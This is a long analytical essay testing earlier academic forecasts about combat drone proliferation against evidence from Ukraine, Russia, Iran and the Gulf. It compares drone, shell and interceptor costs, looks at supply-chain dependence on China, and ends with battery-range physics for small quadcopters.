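The Gillis were even further off on Iran. Its Shahed-136 is a one-way attack drone, and Russia now builds a modified version, the Geran-2. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* describes commercial components as critical to the Shahed. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone Revolution Is Forcing Europe to Rethink the Economics of War* puts the cost to Russia at roughly $35,000 to $60,000 per drone. It also reports that Taiwan paid Anduril, a US arms company, over $1 million each for 291 of its long-range Altius drones. That price includes training and support, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the same money would pay for about 4,800 to 8,300 Shaheds. In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed to the trouble that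 Iran's drones had recently caused the US and Gulf-state militaries.

Iran and Russia accepted a much less capable aircraft than the Reaper, which let them skip most of the steps at which France had failed. A one-way drone needs no landing gear or fuel for a return trip, and one that flies to a fixed point needs no crew watching a video feed.

Russia has since added some of those abilities back. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian sources published footage in October 2025 that reportedly shows a new Shahed variant hitting a moving locomotive. Nine years earlier, the Gillis had attributed Russia's inability to hit moving targets to its weak defence electronics industry.

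### Hundreds of small workshops

The claim that building combat drones takes rare industrial skill is hardest to defend in the case of Ukraine. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre on eastern Europe, counts 41 new Ukrainian aerospace companies in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. Some of these may never have built a drone. But the Australian Army Research Centre counts more than 500 Ukrainian firms making FPV drones in 2025, and few of them can have had the laboratories and long experience that the Gillis thought necessary.

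The Irregular Warfare Center describes Ukrainian drone development since 2014 as a bottom-up process, in which soldiers with little money looked for cheap modular equipment that they could keep modifying. This differs from the French way of learning because a workshop that gets a design wrong loses a few inexpensive drones and tries again the next week, while a failed attempt to build a Reaper competitor wastes years.

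They could also borrow the skill from consumer electronics, although the Gillis had thought borrowing from another industry very difficult. Evidence for this was available at the time. In 2015 CNAS noted that DJI, the Chinese company that was the largest maker of hobby drones, had taken in $130 million in 2013 and $500 million in 2014, and expected such drones to become cheaper and more capable. DJI then brought out better models every year. According to CTC Sentinel (2025), its folding Mavic drones became the standard reconnaissance tool for small units in Ukraine, and the 2025 model costs less than $2,500 and has a control range of more than 20 miles. Surveillance drones were one of the types the Gillis tested, and an infantry platoon can now buy a small one from a shop.

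### The parts turned out to be the hard part

The Gillis assumed that parts would be cheap and plentiful and that turning them into a weapon would be difficult. For small drones in Ukraine, nearly the reverse was true. Hundreds of firms learned to assemble drones but depended on one country for the parts.

That dependence has fallen, though how much varies with what is counted. The best recent figures come from ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026) and the Polish outlet Defence24.

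| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Ukraine's imported drone parts that come directly from China | nearly 90% (start of 2024) | 28% (January to August 2026) | Ukrainian customs data, in ABC News |
| Chinese share of components in Ukrainian drones | 100% (start of the war) | about 38% (2025) | Defence24 |
| Origin of the parts in drones made by one company, Vyriy | nearly 90% from China (2023) | 70–80% made in Ukraine (2026) | Vyriy's founder, in ABC News |

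The customs figure is the least reliable guide. Many parts that officially arrive from Poland or the Czech Republic were very likely made in China. "Made in Ukraine" can also mean assembled in Ukraine, as with batteries that Ukrainian firms put together from imported cells. According to Militarnyi, a study by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, and the IRON industry cluster found that Ukraine makes 85% of its frames and housings and 50 to 70% of its communication and control modules. For motors, thermal cameras and the electronics that keep a drone stable in flight, the share is at most 25%.

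Magnets are one part that a workshop cannot improvise. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* estimates that each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of neodymium magnet, and cites US government figures that China makes about 90% of the world's sintered magnets of this kind. Ukraine has the capacity to make roughly eight million FPV drones a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). At four motors each, that many quadcopters would need about 160 to 480 tonnes of magnets. RUSI (2025) reported that China was limiting or closely scrutinising Ukraine's access to these magnets, and that it had restricted exports of germanium, which is used in thermal cameras.

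So far China's controls have delayed shipments and raised prices without stopping them. A complete cut-off would be much worse. An executive at a company that makes drone cameras said that without Chinese supplies "we are blinded". Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, told ABC News that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60% and cut output by a similar amount. A 60% cost increase alone would cut what a fixed budget buys by only about 38%, so he presumably also expects shortages of Western parts.

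In August 2026 Kyiv reportedly secured an exemption from EU procurement rules so that it could buy Chinese drone components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026). Russia also depends on Chinese components. Ukrainian military intelligence examined wreckage in 2025 and traced 60 to 65% of the components in Russian drones to China, according to Kohanets's *Chinese Components Dominate Russian Drones Used Against Ukraine, Says Intelligence Report*.

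The Gillis were right that a country cannot fight a drone war without a deep industrial base somewhere, but wrong that it has to own one. Both armies have relied on Chinese industry for more than four years, and China's government could make this much harder for either of them.

### Renting a satellite link

In 2016 the Gillis wrote that most countries had no communications satellites, and so could not fly drones beyond line of sight or much beyond 100 kilometres. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor, had already described a possible way round this in his June 2014 review of the working paper. He compared a country buying American drones to someone buying an Apple TV, a modest piece of hardware that gives access to somebody else's network. He expected buyers to "lease" the network, and even close allies to dislike the arrangement.

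Anderson was thinking of US military systems. The network that mattered in Ukraine was Starlink, which is commercial. For a while Russia, an enemy of the United States, used it too, without having to launch any satellites for it. The Molniya is a cheap Russian drone, made partly of plywood and foam, with an average range of 30 kilometres. Russian units began fitting Starlink terminals to it in late 2025, and in January 2026 they were hitting vehicles on the highway between Pokrovsk and Pavlohrad, at depths of up to 100 kilometres according to the Institute for the Study of War. They also put terminals on a larger drone, the BM-35. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, recorded BM-35s with Starlink reaching Dnipro and attacking Kyiv on 26 January.

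SpaceX's block on Russian users in February was the landlord problem Anderson had worried about. The Institute for the Study of War did not expect the block to stop strikes nearer the front. Russian forces were already building mesh networks, in which radios pass signals to one another, and using "mothership" drones to carry FPV drones forward. The Gillis had ruled out using drones as relays in defended airspace because they would be too easy to shoot down. Drone relays have turned out to be possible there, at least with drones cheap enough to replace.

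Rented links explain only the deeper strikes, though. An ordinary FPV drone flying a few kilometres to the next trench did not need a satellite, so its price did not include the billions that the Gillis quoted.

### Armed groups and other wars

The claim about mortars and car bombs came into doubt within months, when Islamic State began using armed drones in Iraq. The group had plenty of mortars and car bombs but still found drones worth paying for. This doesn't prove that drones were better value, since the group may have wanted the videos as much as the casualties.

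Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) predicted in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* that drones would be useful to militants and autocrats. A car bomb often kills the driver, while a small drone with explosives attached can be about as precise as a suicide bomber without the group losing a member. Autocrats, they predicted, could use drones to repress their own people without persuading large numbers of soldiers to shoot.

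They were nearly as sceptical about drones in wars between states as the Gillis, who cited their forthcoming article as support. They expected "current-generation" drones to have minimal impact in such wars, because air defences could shoot them down and their range, speed and lethality were limited. They expected the real effect to come in the medium to long term, possibly through swarming, stealth and higher speed. That was a fair hedge, and 2022 can reasonably be called the medium term. But the drones that mattered most in Ukraine were small aircraft built from parts much like those on sale in 2016. They were not stealthy, and most did not swarm. What had changed was the number that armies were prepared to buy and lose.

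Drones have continued to spread since then. On 28 January 2024 a drone launched by an armed group killed three American soldiers in Jordan, which Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* calls the first recorded US deaths from enemy drones. In Myanmar, groups fighting the military government that took power in 2021 have bombed its positions with adapted commercial drones and homemade ones. In Sudan's civil war, which began in 2023, both the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have relied heavily on imported drones, many of them larger models. Forces in these two wars got around the barriers the Gillis described by adapting commercial drones, building their own, or getting them from foreign suppliers.

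*What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a worldwide rise since early 2024 in attacks that deliberately target civilians with small, cheap, short-range drones. Greenwood keeps a public map of these attacks, compiled from open sources. Such counts partly reflect how hard people are looking, but this one still makes the Gillis' forecast that poor countries and armed groups would not cause instability with drones look complacent.

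### Training, money and organisation

The part of the Gillis' argument about people has held up best. An FPV team needs a few soldiers, not 300, but they have to be well trained. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), who interviewed people across Ukraine's drone effort for the London School of Economics, credit its results to an ecosystem of soldiers, volunteers, NGOs and drone schools, which they call "the crew". This is very close to the Gillis' concept, but volunteers and charities built much of Ukraine's ecosystem, and they did so during the war.

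Russia has been building its own version from the top down. Crews from its specialist drone organisation, the Rubikon centre, hunt Ukrainian supply vehicles, robots and heavy bomber drones. Russia has also set up a separate military school for drone officers, according to *Drone Warfare And Officer Training*.

Organisational problems have slowed rich states too. The Gillis warned in 2014 that using drones was a major organisational challenge even for the United States, Israel and the biggest European countries, but they also thought that America's lead in drones would probably last and might widen. Kunertova, writing when the lessons of Ukraine were starting to be understood, notes that Western armed forces had largely operated without dedicated small-drone units and had no equivalent of small armed drones. Euronews (2026) carried a similar complaint about European procurement's long planning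 cycles and preference for big contractors. In March 2026 Armin Papperger, who runs the German arms company Rheinmetall, was still dismissive of Ukraine's drone innovations, and the Carnegie Endowment saw the same attitude in some Western militaries. An army that has Reapers and fighter jets has less reason to learn to fight with quadcopters, and many of its people have careers that would suffer if it did.

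Money still limits how many drones a force can field. OSW reported in 2025 that a Ukrainian brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed about 2,500. The Australian Army Research Centre said Ukraine could double its 2025 output in 2026 if it received international funding. Hundreds of small firms can produce millions of drones when a government or its allies will buy them, but no armed group has come near those numbers.

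The Gillis' forecast would have held up better if they had separated big drones from small ones, as Michael Kreuzer did in the same period. He too thought that organisation would limit who could adopt drones, but in his 2014 study he expected a limited spread for large "strategic" drones and a wide one for tactical drones. Ten years later, in a review that shares the title *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* with the Gillis' article, he judged that he had been largely right.

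The Gillis have since defended a narrower position. In *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), they and two co-authors conceded "some truth" in the idea that cheap, expendable drones help weaker sides, but argued that such drones still need costly technology to work against good defences and that drones had so far widened gaps in power. In a brief three months later, Andrea Gilli expected small commercial-type drones to become more important and make battlefields deadlier, without revolutionising war. In June 2026 Ukraine launched about 50% more FPV drones than Russia, a much larger and richer country, using foreign money and Chinese parts.

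## The argument that cheap drones would lose to cheap shells

An army that can build drones by the million gains little if the enemy can shoot them down for less than they cost. Shmuel Shmuel, an analyst at the Israeli military's Dado Center, predicted this outcome in *The Coming Swarm Might Be Dead on Arrival* (2018), an article for the defence website War on the Rocks.

Shmuel questioned one proposed use of drones. The Pentagon was looking for a way past the belts of missiles, mines and jammers that China or Russia could use to keep US forces out of a region, and enthusiasts proposed swarms of cheap autonomous machines. Shmuel defined a swarm as many autonomous units converging on one target from several directions. He hedged his title with "might" and wrote that drones would have their place on the battlefield, singly or in swarms, asking only that enthusiasts add some caveats.

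### From the price of a bomb to an "iron law"

Shmuel agreed with his opponents that nobody can keep shooting down $200 drones with $3 million missiles. He also agreed that cheap weapons in large numbers would change war, but he thought those weapons would be shells rather than drones.

In his view, guidance makes a weapon expensive. His example was the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one. The kit cost roughly $25,000, almost five times as much as the $5,400 bomb. Range raised the price further, to $1.4 million for a missile that an aircraft can release from far away. Manufacturers already understood this technology and mass-produced it, so he thought a big price cut was unlikely. An unguided 155 mm artillery shell cost only $1,375, and the US Army was on track to buy 203,876 of them in fiscal year 2019.

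He concluded from this that nothing can be cheap, fast, manoeuvrable and long-ranged at once, which he called an "iron law of capability". A very large swarm would need simple machines, limited in speed, range, protection or payload, and probably in all of these.

Slow, fragile, low-flying aircraft are good targets for anti-aircraft guns. Shmuel noted that such guns caused between 13% and 44% of aircraft losses from February to May 1944, and that ground fire in the 2003 battle of Karbala took 29 of 31 American Apache helicopters out of the fight. The electronics that make a swarm possible also help the defender, because modern radars and computers can aim a cheap shell much better than gunners could in 1944.

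Finally, he compared prices. He assumed that a 105 mm shell costing $3,000 would destroy any drone within 50 metres, while military drones cost from $28,000 to several million dollars each. Drone prices would have to fall "by orders of magnitude" to match the price of one shell, and further if a shell destroyed several drones. He added that guns would need missiles, electronic warfare and many sensors alongside them.

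### How many shells a drone is worth

Guns win on cost as long as the shells fired per drone destroyed cost less than the drone. At $3,000 a shell, a crew could fire an average of nine shells for each $28,000 drone it destroys and still spend slightly less than the attacker. If the drone costs $500, each shell has to destroy six drones to break even.

Shmuel's argument depends on how many shells it would take to shoot down a drone, but he never estimated that number. His wartime figure, that guns caused 44% of aircraft losses, doesn't help, because guns could cause that share and still fire thousands of shells for each aircraft they shot down. Drones in Ukraine can likewise miss most of the time and still cause most of the casualties.

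The 50-metre radius is also generous. He based it on the chance that fragments disable people on the ground, and by his own account the German 88 mm shell had an effective radius of about 18 metres against aircraft. A sphere with a 50-metre radius has 21 times the volume of one with an 18-metre radius. For one shell to bring down six drones, they would have to be flying about 44 metres apart if the radius is 50 metres, and about 16 metres apart if it is 18. Drones that converge from several directions don't need to fly that close together until the last moment.

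The price gap was also smaller than he said. A fall from $28,000 to $3,000 is ninefold, and a fall to $1,375, the price of an ordinary artillery shell, is about 20-fold, or about one order of magnitude. His phrase is accurate only if each shell reliably destroys several drones. At six drones per $3,000 shell, the price would need to fall 56-fold.

### What drones have actually cost

FPV drones cost far less than $28,000 from the start, and their price has hardly changed. Early in the war, The Economist's *How racing drones are used as improvised missiles in Ukraine* priced one model at $700 and reported that an activist was raising money for 500 others at $351 each. PBS reported a cost of roughly $400 in 2023, CNAS (2024) gave the same figure for a simple model, and Just Security put the price at $300 to $400 in early 2026. *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (Koval, 2026), which includes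 an interview with Valerii Zarubin, co-founder of the Ukrainian manufacturer BlueBird Tech, puts the company's 10-inch FPV drone at about $360. Ukrainian drones of that size cost roughly $230 to $800, depending on what they carry.

Shmuel's argument depended on drone prices not falling 56-fold, but the $400 price is a seventieth of his lowest figure. He used the Army's 203,876 shells to show how many copies of a really cheap weapon an army can buy. If Firsov's estimate of 8 to 9 million is right, Ukraine will make about 40 times that many FPV drones this year.

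The price of the Shahed has fallen, but nobody outside Russia knows exactly how far. Leaked documents from 2022 show Iran charging Russia over $370,000 per drone at first and about $193,000 per drone for an order of 6,000, according to UNITED24 Media. Those prices are a poor guide to what a Shahed costs to build, because the $1.75 billion contract also covered technology, equipment and software. The War Zone's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?* reports that the planners expected a cost of about $48,800 once Russia made the drones itself. Upgrades had instead brought it to around $80,000 by April 2024, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). Ukrainian intelligence told CNN that the cost was about $70,000 in 2025 and that one factory was making more than 5,500 drones a month, according to NDTV's *Russia Builds Shahed-136 Drones Independently, Tensions With Iran Rise*.

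Other estimates are lower. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* uses $35,000, which it calls conservatively high. Ukrainian analysts consider $50,000 to $70,000 more realistic. Ukraine's long-range FP-1 costs $55,000 to $75,000, according to LB.ua (2026). Nearly all these figures are above $28,000, so Shmuel's price was about right for one-way attack drones, and if anything a little low.

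### The wrong price list

Shmuel took most of his prices from a Pentagon budget request, which lists what the Pentagon buys. Those are prices for a procurement category, but his argument depended on the cost of getting a small amount of explosive to a target that may be moving. In The Economist's comparison, a Switchblade cost about $75,000 and the FPV model cost $700, although both are small aircraft that soldiers fly into a target.

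Other weapons for the same job cost even more. CNAS put a GPS-guided shell at close to $100,000 and a Javelin anti-tank missile at around twice that. An army could buy 250 simple FPV drones for the price of the shell. If 99 out of every 100 drones missed, a hit would cost $40,000, less than half the price of the shell. The comparison somewhat favors the drone because a big shell does more damage, but the price difference is large enough to make up for that.

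The JDAM was a misleading basis for estimating the cost of guidance. Its kit has to steer a heavy bomb dropped from a fast aircraft, while a soldier steers an FPV drone using a camera and radio much like those in hobby drones.

Shmuel had evidence of lower drone prices. He mentioned the drone attacks on Russian forces in Syria as a threat that guns could handle. The home-made drones that attacked the bases there eight months before his article cost perhaps a couple of thousand dollars each. At $2,000 a drone, a crew firing $3,000 shells spends more than the attacker even if every shell hits.

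Cheap parts from the hobby and phone markets account for much of the low price, as Hambling expected in 2015, and loose standards account for some of the rest. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* calls the Geran, the Russian version of the Shahed, a crude weapon by most technical measures. Its engineers taped a Raspberry Pi minicomputer and two Chinese modems to the outside of the drone so that it could report its position, and moved the unit inside only after it proved useful. They also accept that a meaningful fraction of the drones they launch will be experiments. Ukrainian forces shot down one Geran a week after the factory fitted its satellite receiver, a pace that leaves no time for lengthy certification.

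A drone that isn't meant to return can also use a simpler engine, since the engine only has to run for one flight. According to CSIS, Ukrainians recovered a Shahed in October 2024 whose engine had neither a starter nor a flywheel.

An army that buys drones under its normal purchasing rules pays much more. Zarubin told Koval that 10-inch FPV drones in a US programme called Drone Dominance cost around $5,000 to produce, about 14 times the price of his own. He attributes the difference to parts from outside China, long development and approval cycles, and profit margins of up to 500%, compared with under 100% in Ukraine. He sells a competing product, so he has a reason to make American drones look overpriced, but the first two causes are plausible. At $5,000 a drone, the defender breaks even at 1.7 shells per kill, and Shmuel's argument starts to look reasonable again.

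Ukrainian prices also may not fall much further. Zarubin says that making more drones has not made his cheaper. Chinese components can take up to six months to arrive, and his industry borrows at 2 to 7% a month. At those rates, six months of simple interest would add $60 to $210 to the cost of a $500 drone financed entirely with loans. Manufacturers also spread production over dozens of small sites because they fear Russian strikes. Sharp swings in component prices put contracts for drones that trail a fibre-optic cable at risk, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front*.

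Jack Watling of RUSI raised a better objection, one closer to Shmuel's. To have a good chance of destroying an armoured vehicle, he and his colleagues argued, an FPV drone needs infrared sensors, a high-quality radio, a fairly big antenna and enough thrust to carry 5 kilograms of explosive. RUSI's *How cheap drones are transforming warfare in Ukraine* (2024) presents this as a reason to doubt that effective drones will stay cheap. This is the iron law on a smaller scale, and each improvement probably does cost money. But two years later the top of Koval's price range was still only about $800, roughly a quarter of the price of Shmuel's shell.

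### The guns return, and a drone joins them

Shmuel was right that guns would come back. At first Ukraine shot at Shaheds with Patriots and other expensive missiles. The analyst Kelly Grieco told Middle East Eye that this was "simply not sustainable" and that Ukraine turned to cheaper weapons such as the Gepard, a Cold War anti-aircraft gun vehicle. Ukrainians have also fitted rapid-fire Miniguns to An-28 transport planes, and mobile teams shoot at Shaheds with heavy machine guns. According to CSIS, acoustic sensors, mobile teams and electronic warfare units work from a shared picture that can run on a tablet. This is very close to the network of sensors and simple guns that Shmuel recommended, although the Gepard fires 35 mm rounds, far smaller than his 105 mm shells.

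He did not foresee that one of the best cheap weapons against drones would be interceptor drones, which chase incoming drones and destroy them in flight. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said that they cost up to $3,000 on average, the price of Shmuel's shell. Zarubin puts the cost of a kill lower, at $1,500 to $2,000. By late April one model, the P1-Sun, had shot down more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). In February, Just Security reports, interceptors made 70% of the Shahed kills in the Kyiv region, and Ukrainian firms were producing up to 1,000 interceptors a day.

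The calculation for shells also applies to interceptors. The table shows how many $3,000 shells or interceptors a defender can fire for each drone destroyed before spending more than the attacker.

| Drone | Price | Shots at break-even | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest military drone, 2018 | $28,000 | 9.3 | Shmuel |
| 10-inch FPV drone, Ukrainian, 2026 | $360 | 0.12 | Koval |
| 10-inch FPV drone, US programme, 2026 | $5,000 | 1.7 | Koval |
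| Shahed, lower estimate | $35,000 | 11.7 | CSIS |
| Shahed, higher estimate | $70,000 | 23.3 | NDTV |
| FP-1, 2026 | $55,000–75,000 | 18.3–25 | LB.ua |

Ukraine would run out of interceptors long before shooting down Shaheds cost it more than the Shaheds cost Russia. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts 2,500 Russian long-range drones in the week of 11 to 17 May. Even if Ukrainian factories made 1,000 interceptors a day, they could supply fewer than three for each of those drones, while the price of one Shahed would buy at least 11.

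### Million-dollar missiles in the Gulf

Guns and interceptors only help countries that have them. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran fired drones and missiles at the Gulf states. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counts 1,422 drones and 246 missiles over the United Arab Emirates alone in the first eight days. The drones did some direct damage, but CSIS judges that Iran used them more to disrupt infrastructure and make defenders use up expensive interceptor missiles.

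A Patriot missile costs roughly $3 million according to Small Wars Journal's *Burning Patriots, Borrowing Lessons* (2026), or about $4 million according to ORF Middle East, which prices a Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000. US protocol is to fire at least two missiles at a target (Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US*), so the defender spends 120 to 400 times what the attacker does. Production speed also favors the attacker, since a Patriot can take more than two years to build and Iran can make over 200 Shaheds a month.

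Small Wars Journal's claim that US and allied forces intercepted over 1,600 projectiles in this campaign, "largely" with Patriots, is hard to believe. Using two Patriots on each would take 3,200 missiles, and Zarubin puts US production at about 600 a year. Fighter jets, guns or cheaper missiles probably stopped many of the drones. Zarubin also cites reports that the defenders used around 800 Patriots in the first five days, which is more plausible but still equals 16 months of production. They must have fired some of those 800 at ballistic missiles, which are threatening enough to justify a Patriot's price.

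The shortage looks real. JINSA, a US think tank, estimates that Bahrain may have used up to 87% of its Patriots and the Emirates and Kuwait about 75% of theirs, according to Fox News. Shmuel complained in 2018 that many Western militaries had ignored anti-aircraft guns for years, and the Gulf campaign is good evidence that his complaint was justified.

### How many long-range drones get through

CSIS estimates from Ukrainian air force data that about 90% of the long-range drones Russia launched at Ukraine between September 2022 and December 2024 failed to reach a target, including those that crashed or got lost on their own. The rate has varied widely from month to month. According to CSIS, Ukraine stopped 77% of Gerans in February 2024 and 97% that May. Kossov (2026) reports in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* that the overall interception rate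 had fallen to 80.2% in December 2025 and recovered to 90% by March 2026.

These are Ukrainian claims, and Russia adds cheap decoys to its attacks. A defender that shoots down many decoys can report a high interception rate while a larger share of the armed drones gets through than that rate suggests. CSIS could not separate decoys from armed drones in its data.

Russia responded to the cheap defences with faster drones. By Harasym and colleagues' count, it launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began stopping a smaller share of the total. The newest common model, the Geran-4, can reach about 500 kilometres an hour. Faster drones can cut the time a mobile gun crew has to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. By August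 Russia was making 3,000 Geran-4s a month (bne IntelliNews, *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*).

Ukraine has partly caught up. In October it was intercepting nearly 60% of Geran-4s, and 80% in some attacks, using F-16 and Mirage fighters as well as gun crews and interceptors (Murdoch (2026), in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*). At the end of November the General Staff claimed to have shot down 77% of jet drones and 91% of slower drones over one week. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculates that 255 jet drones and roughly 70 slower ones escaped, so Russia must have launched around 1,100 jet drones and 780 slower ones. Jet drones were about three-fifths of the launches and nearly four-fifths of those that escaped, although drones that escape can still miss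 their targets.

The jet-powered drones are the best evidence for the iron law. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans find that Russia's one-way attack drones became progressively more expensive as their designers tried to beat guns, jamming and interceptors. They expect future versions to become more like cruise missiles in ability and cost, even if Russia then fields fewer of them. Shmuel had said that better drones would be more expensive and that armies would buy fewer of them. He was right about the expense, but so far Russia has bought the more expensive drones in large numbers.

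### Who wins the exchange

Shmuel's shells cost far more than FPV drones. One $3,000 shell would have to destroy more than eight $360 drones to cost less than its targets, and crews usually fly the drones one at a time. A machine-gun burst costs less than an FPV drone, so guns could work in principle, but every truck and trench that a drone might attack would need an alert gunner beside it. The other cheap defences are nets, which Ukrainian gun crews put up in layers over their howitzers, and jamming, which also has limits.

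FPV drones also look cheaper per casualty than the artillery they supplement. Ukraine launched about 17 drones for each Russian casualty it credited to them in June 2026, which comes to about $6,800 at $400 per drone. Russian guns fired more than 110 shells per casualty, so they could match that cost only if a shell cost about $60. At Shmuel's American price of $1,375 per shell, the cost would be about $150,000 per casualty. The comparison leaves out the cost of the pilots, the reconnaissance drones and the mortar fire that often hit the target first. It also ignores artillery's value in keeping soldiers under cover.

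Kaushal and Cranny-Evans call FPV drones effective but inefficient, and compare Jajcay's 43% hit rate with the 99% reliability that the US Army expects of a 155 mm shell. But reliability here measures whether a shell explodes, not whether it hits its target.

None of this settles Shmuel's claim about autonomous swarms. Human pilots still flew most of the drones in Ukraine in 2024, so both armies avoided the research costs that he expected autonomy to add. His argument failed for human-piloted drones, which were not really his subject but were the drones that a reader in 2018 most needed to hear about.

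Whether a one-way attack drone costs more than the defence against it depends almost entirely on what the defender fires. If one $3,000 interceptor destroys a $50,000 Shahed, the attacker has spent nearly 17 times as much as the defender. If it takes two Patriot missiles at $3 million each, the defender has spent 120 times as much as the attacker. In Ukraine the cost comparison now favours the defender against slower drones, as Shmuel predicted, but it is less clear against jet-powered ones.

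Counting only shots leaves out the damage done by drones that get through. At $35,000 per Shahed and a 10% success rate, Russia pays about $350,000 for each target it strikes. CSIS estimates that the Kh-22, Russia's most cost-effective missile, costs around $1 million per target struck. The missile's warhead is about 20 times heavier, so it costs roughly one-seventh as much per pound of explosive delivered. But the Shahed's 110-pound warhead is often enough for a transformer or a fuel tank.

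The defender also has to guard every site the attacker might choose. Russia cannot protect all its dispersed sites, and it has been using up short-range air-defence missiles faster than it can make them, according to the RUSI study that Militarnyi summarises. If Ukraine sends 100 to 150 FP-1s at a well-defended target and ten arrive, the raid costs between $5.5 million and $11.3 million, or up to about $1.1 million per arriving drone. That cost is reasonable for hitting an oil refinery but far too high for hitting a truck. In August 2026 Ukraine was launching an average of 300 long-range drones a day, and by the end of the month Russia was producing about 80,000 tonnes of petrol a day against demand of about 115,000 (Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026)).

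## The argument that batteries would keep them short-ranged

A $400 drone is good value only if it can reach a worthwhile target. Before 2020, technical guides consistently described most small drones as short-ranged, because batteries store little energy for their weight. This was true of the drones on sale at the time.

### Twenty minutes and a few kilometres

Sayler's *A World of Proliferated Drones* (2015), a CNAS primer, reported that most advanced hobby drones flew for around 20 minutes and had a range of no more than a couple of kilometres. An hour of flight and 10 kilometres of range required a midsize drone, which cost at least tens of thousands of dollars. The Congressional Research Service's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2015) reported that a drone costing under $200 flew for about ten minutes. *Emerging Unmanned Threats* (2016), by the arms research consultancy ARES, gave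 flight times of 20 to 30 minutes for multicopters, which hover on several propellers, and 60 to 90 minutes for small battery-powered aircraft with wings.

Neither Sayler nor ARES concluded that such drones would stay marginal. Sayler expected their range, payload and endurance to grow, and warned that attackers could launch them in large numbers. ARES said that the radio link, which reached 1 to 10 kilometres on commercial models, often limited range more than the aircraft itself did.

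The fullest version of this argument came slightly later, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter was replying to Aguirre (2020), *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, which argued that autonomous weapons deserved more attention. Aguirre was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on such weapons. The commenter objected that small drones "don't have much range". Micro-drones costing $100 reached only about 100 metres, they wrote, and the longest-range consumer drones "apparently" went 1 to 8 kilometres but cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. They thought a designer could get more range by optimising for it, but not in a weapon that also had to carry a military payload and a computer to fly itself. They accepted that all this could change as drones improved, and expected defences to improve too.

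Aguirre replied that this was highly speculative and assumed that attackers' technology would barely develop. He also cited the Turkish Kargu drone as evidence that such weapons were fairly easy to build. Neither of them did an energy calculation. In a footnote to his post, Aguirre had called the physical limits "quite lax" because gnat-sized drones could fly at 1 kilometre an hour, as gnats do, but a light breeze would carry drones that slow backwards.

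### What half an hour of battery can lift

A multicopter stays up by pushing air downwards. If it gets heavier, it has to push with more force and also make the air move faster. Power is force times speed, so the power needed to hover rises faster than the weight does. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters*, give the formula:

P = (mg)^1.5 ÷ (η × r × √(2πρN))

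Here m is the drone's mass, g is gravitational acceleration, r is the radius of each propeller, N is the number of propellers and ρ is the density of the air. Propeller efficiency, η, is typically about 0.6. The motors turn about 75% of the energy they draw into motion.

A consumer quadcopter might weigh 1 kilogram, including a 300-gram battery, and have propellers 24 centimetres across. *Design Automation and Optimization Methodology for Electric Multicopter UAVs* (2019) gives about 240 watt-hours per kilogram for the most common drone batteries, so this battery holds about 72 watt-hours. According to the formula, the drone needs 77 watts at the propellers to hover, which draws about 103 watts from the battery. It can hover for 42 minutes before the battery is empty, or 34 minutes if the pilot keeps a fifth of the charge in reserve.

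Adding a half-kilogram load raises the weight by 50% and the power needed to hover by 84%, which cuts the hover time to 23 minutes. If hover time fell only in proportion to weight, it would be 28 minutes.

Extra weight reduces a drone's range less than its flight time. Patnaik, Michel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mass Scaling Laws for Energy-Optimal Horizontal Multirotor Flight* that the energy a multicopter needs per metre rises in direct proportion to its weight, provided it flies at its most efficient speed. That speed also rises with weight, so a heavier drone covers more ground in each minute of its shorter flight. They derived this mathematically and confirmed it in flight tests with two drones. Their simulated drones weighed 8 to 16 kilograms and needed about 6.2 joules per metre for each kilogram, or 8.3 after motor losses. The distances in the last column are rough because they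 apply that figure to a much smaller drone.

| Load | Total weight | Power to hover | Hover time | Distance one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 kg | 103 W | 42 min | 31 km |
| 0.5 kg | 1.5 kg | 188 W | 23 min | 21 km |
| 1 kg | 2 kg | 290 W | 15 min | 16 km |

These are best cases with no wind and no reserve, and a real quadcopter of this size might not have the thrust to carry a full kilogram. Measurements show the same pattern, though. *COMET* (2025) reports hover tests in which a two-propeller research drone weighing 1,250 grams flew for 24.3 minutes on 66.6 watt-hours. Raising its weight by 55% reduced its efficiency and roughly doubled the power it needed, so the same battery would have lasted about 12 minutes.

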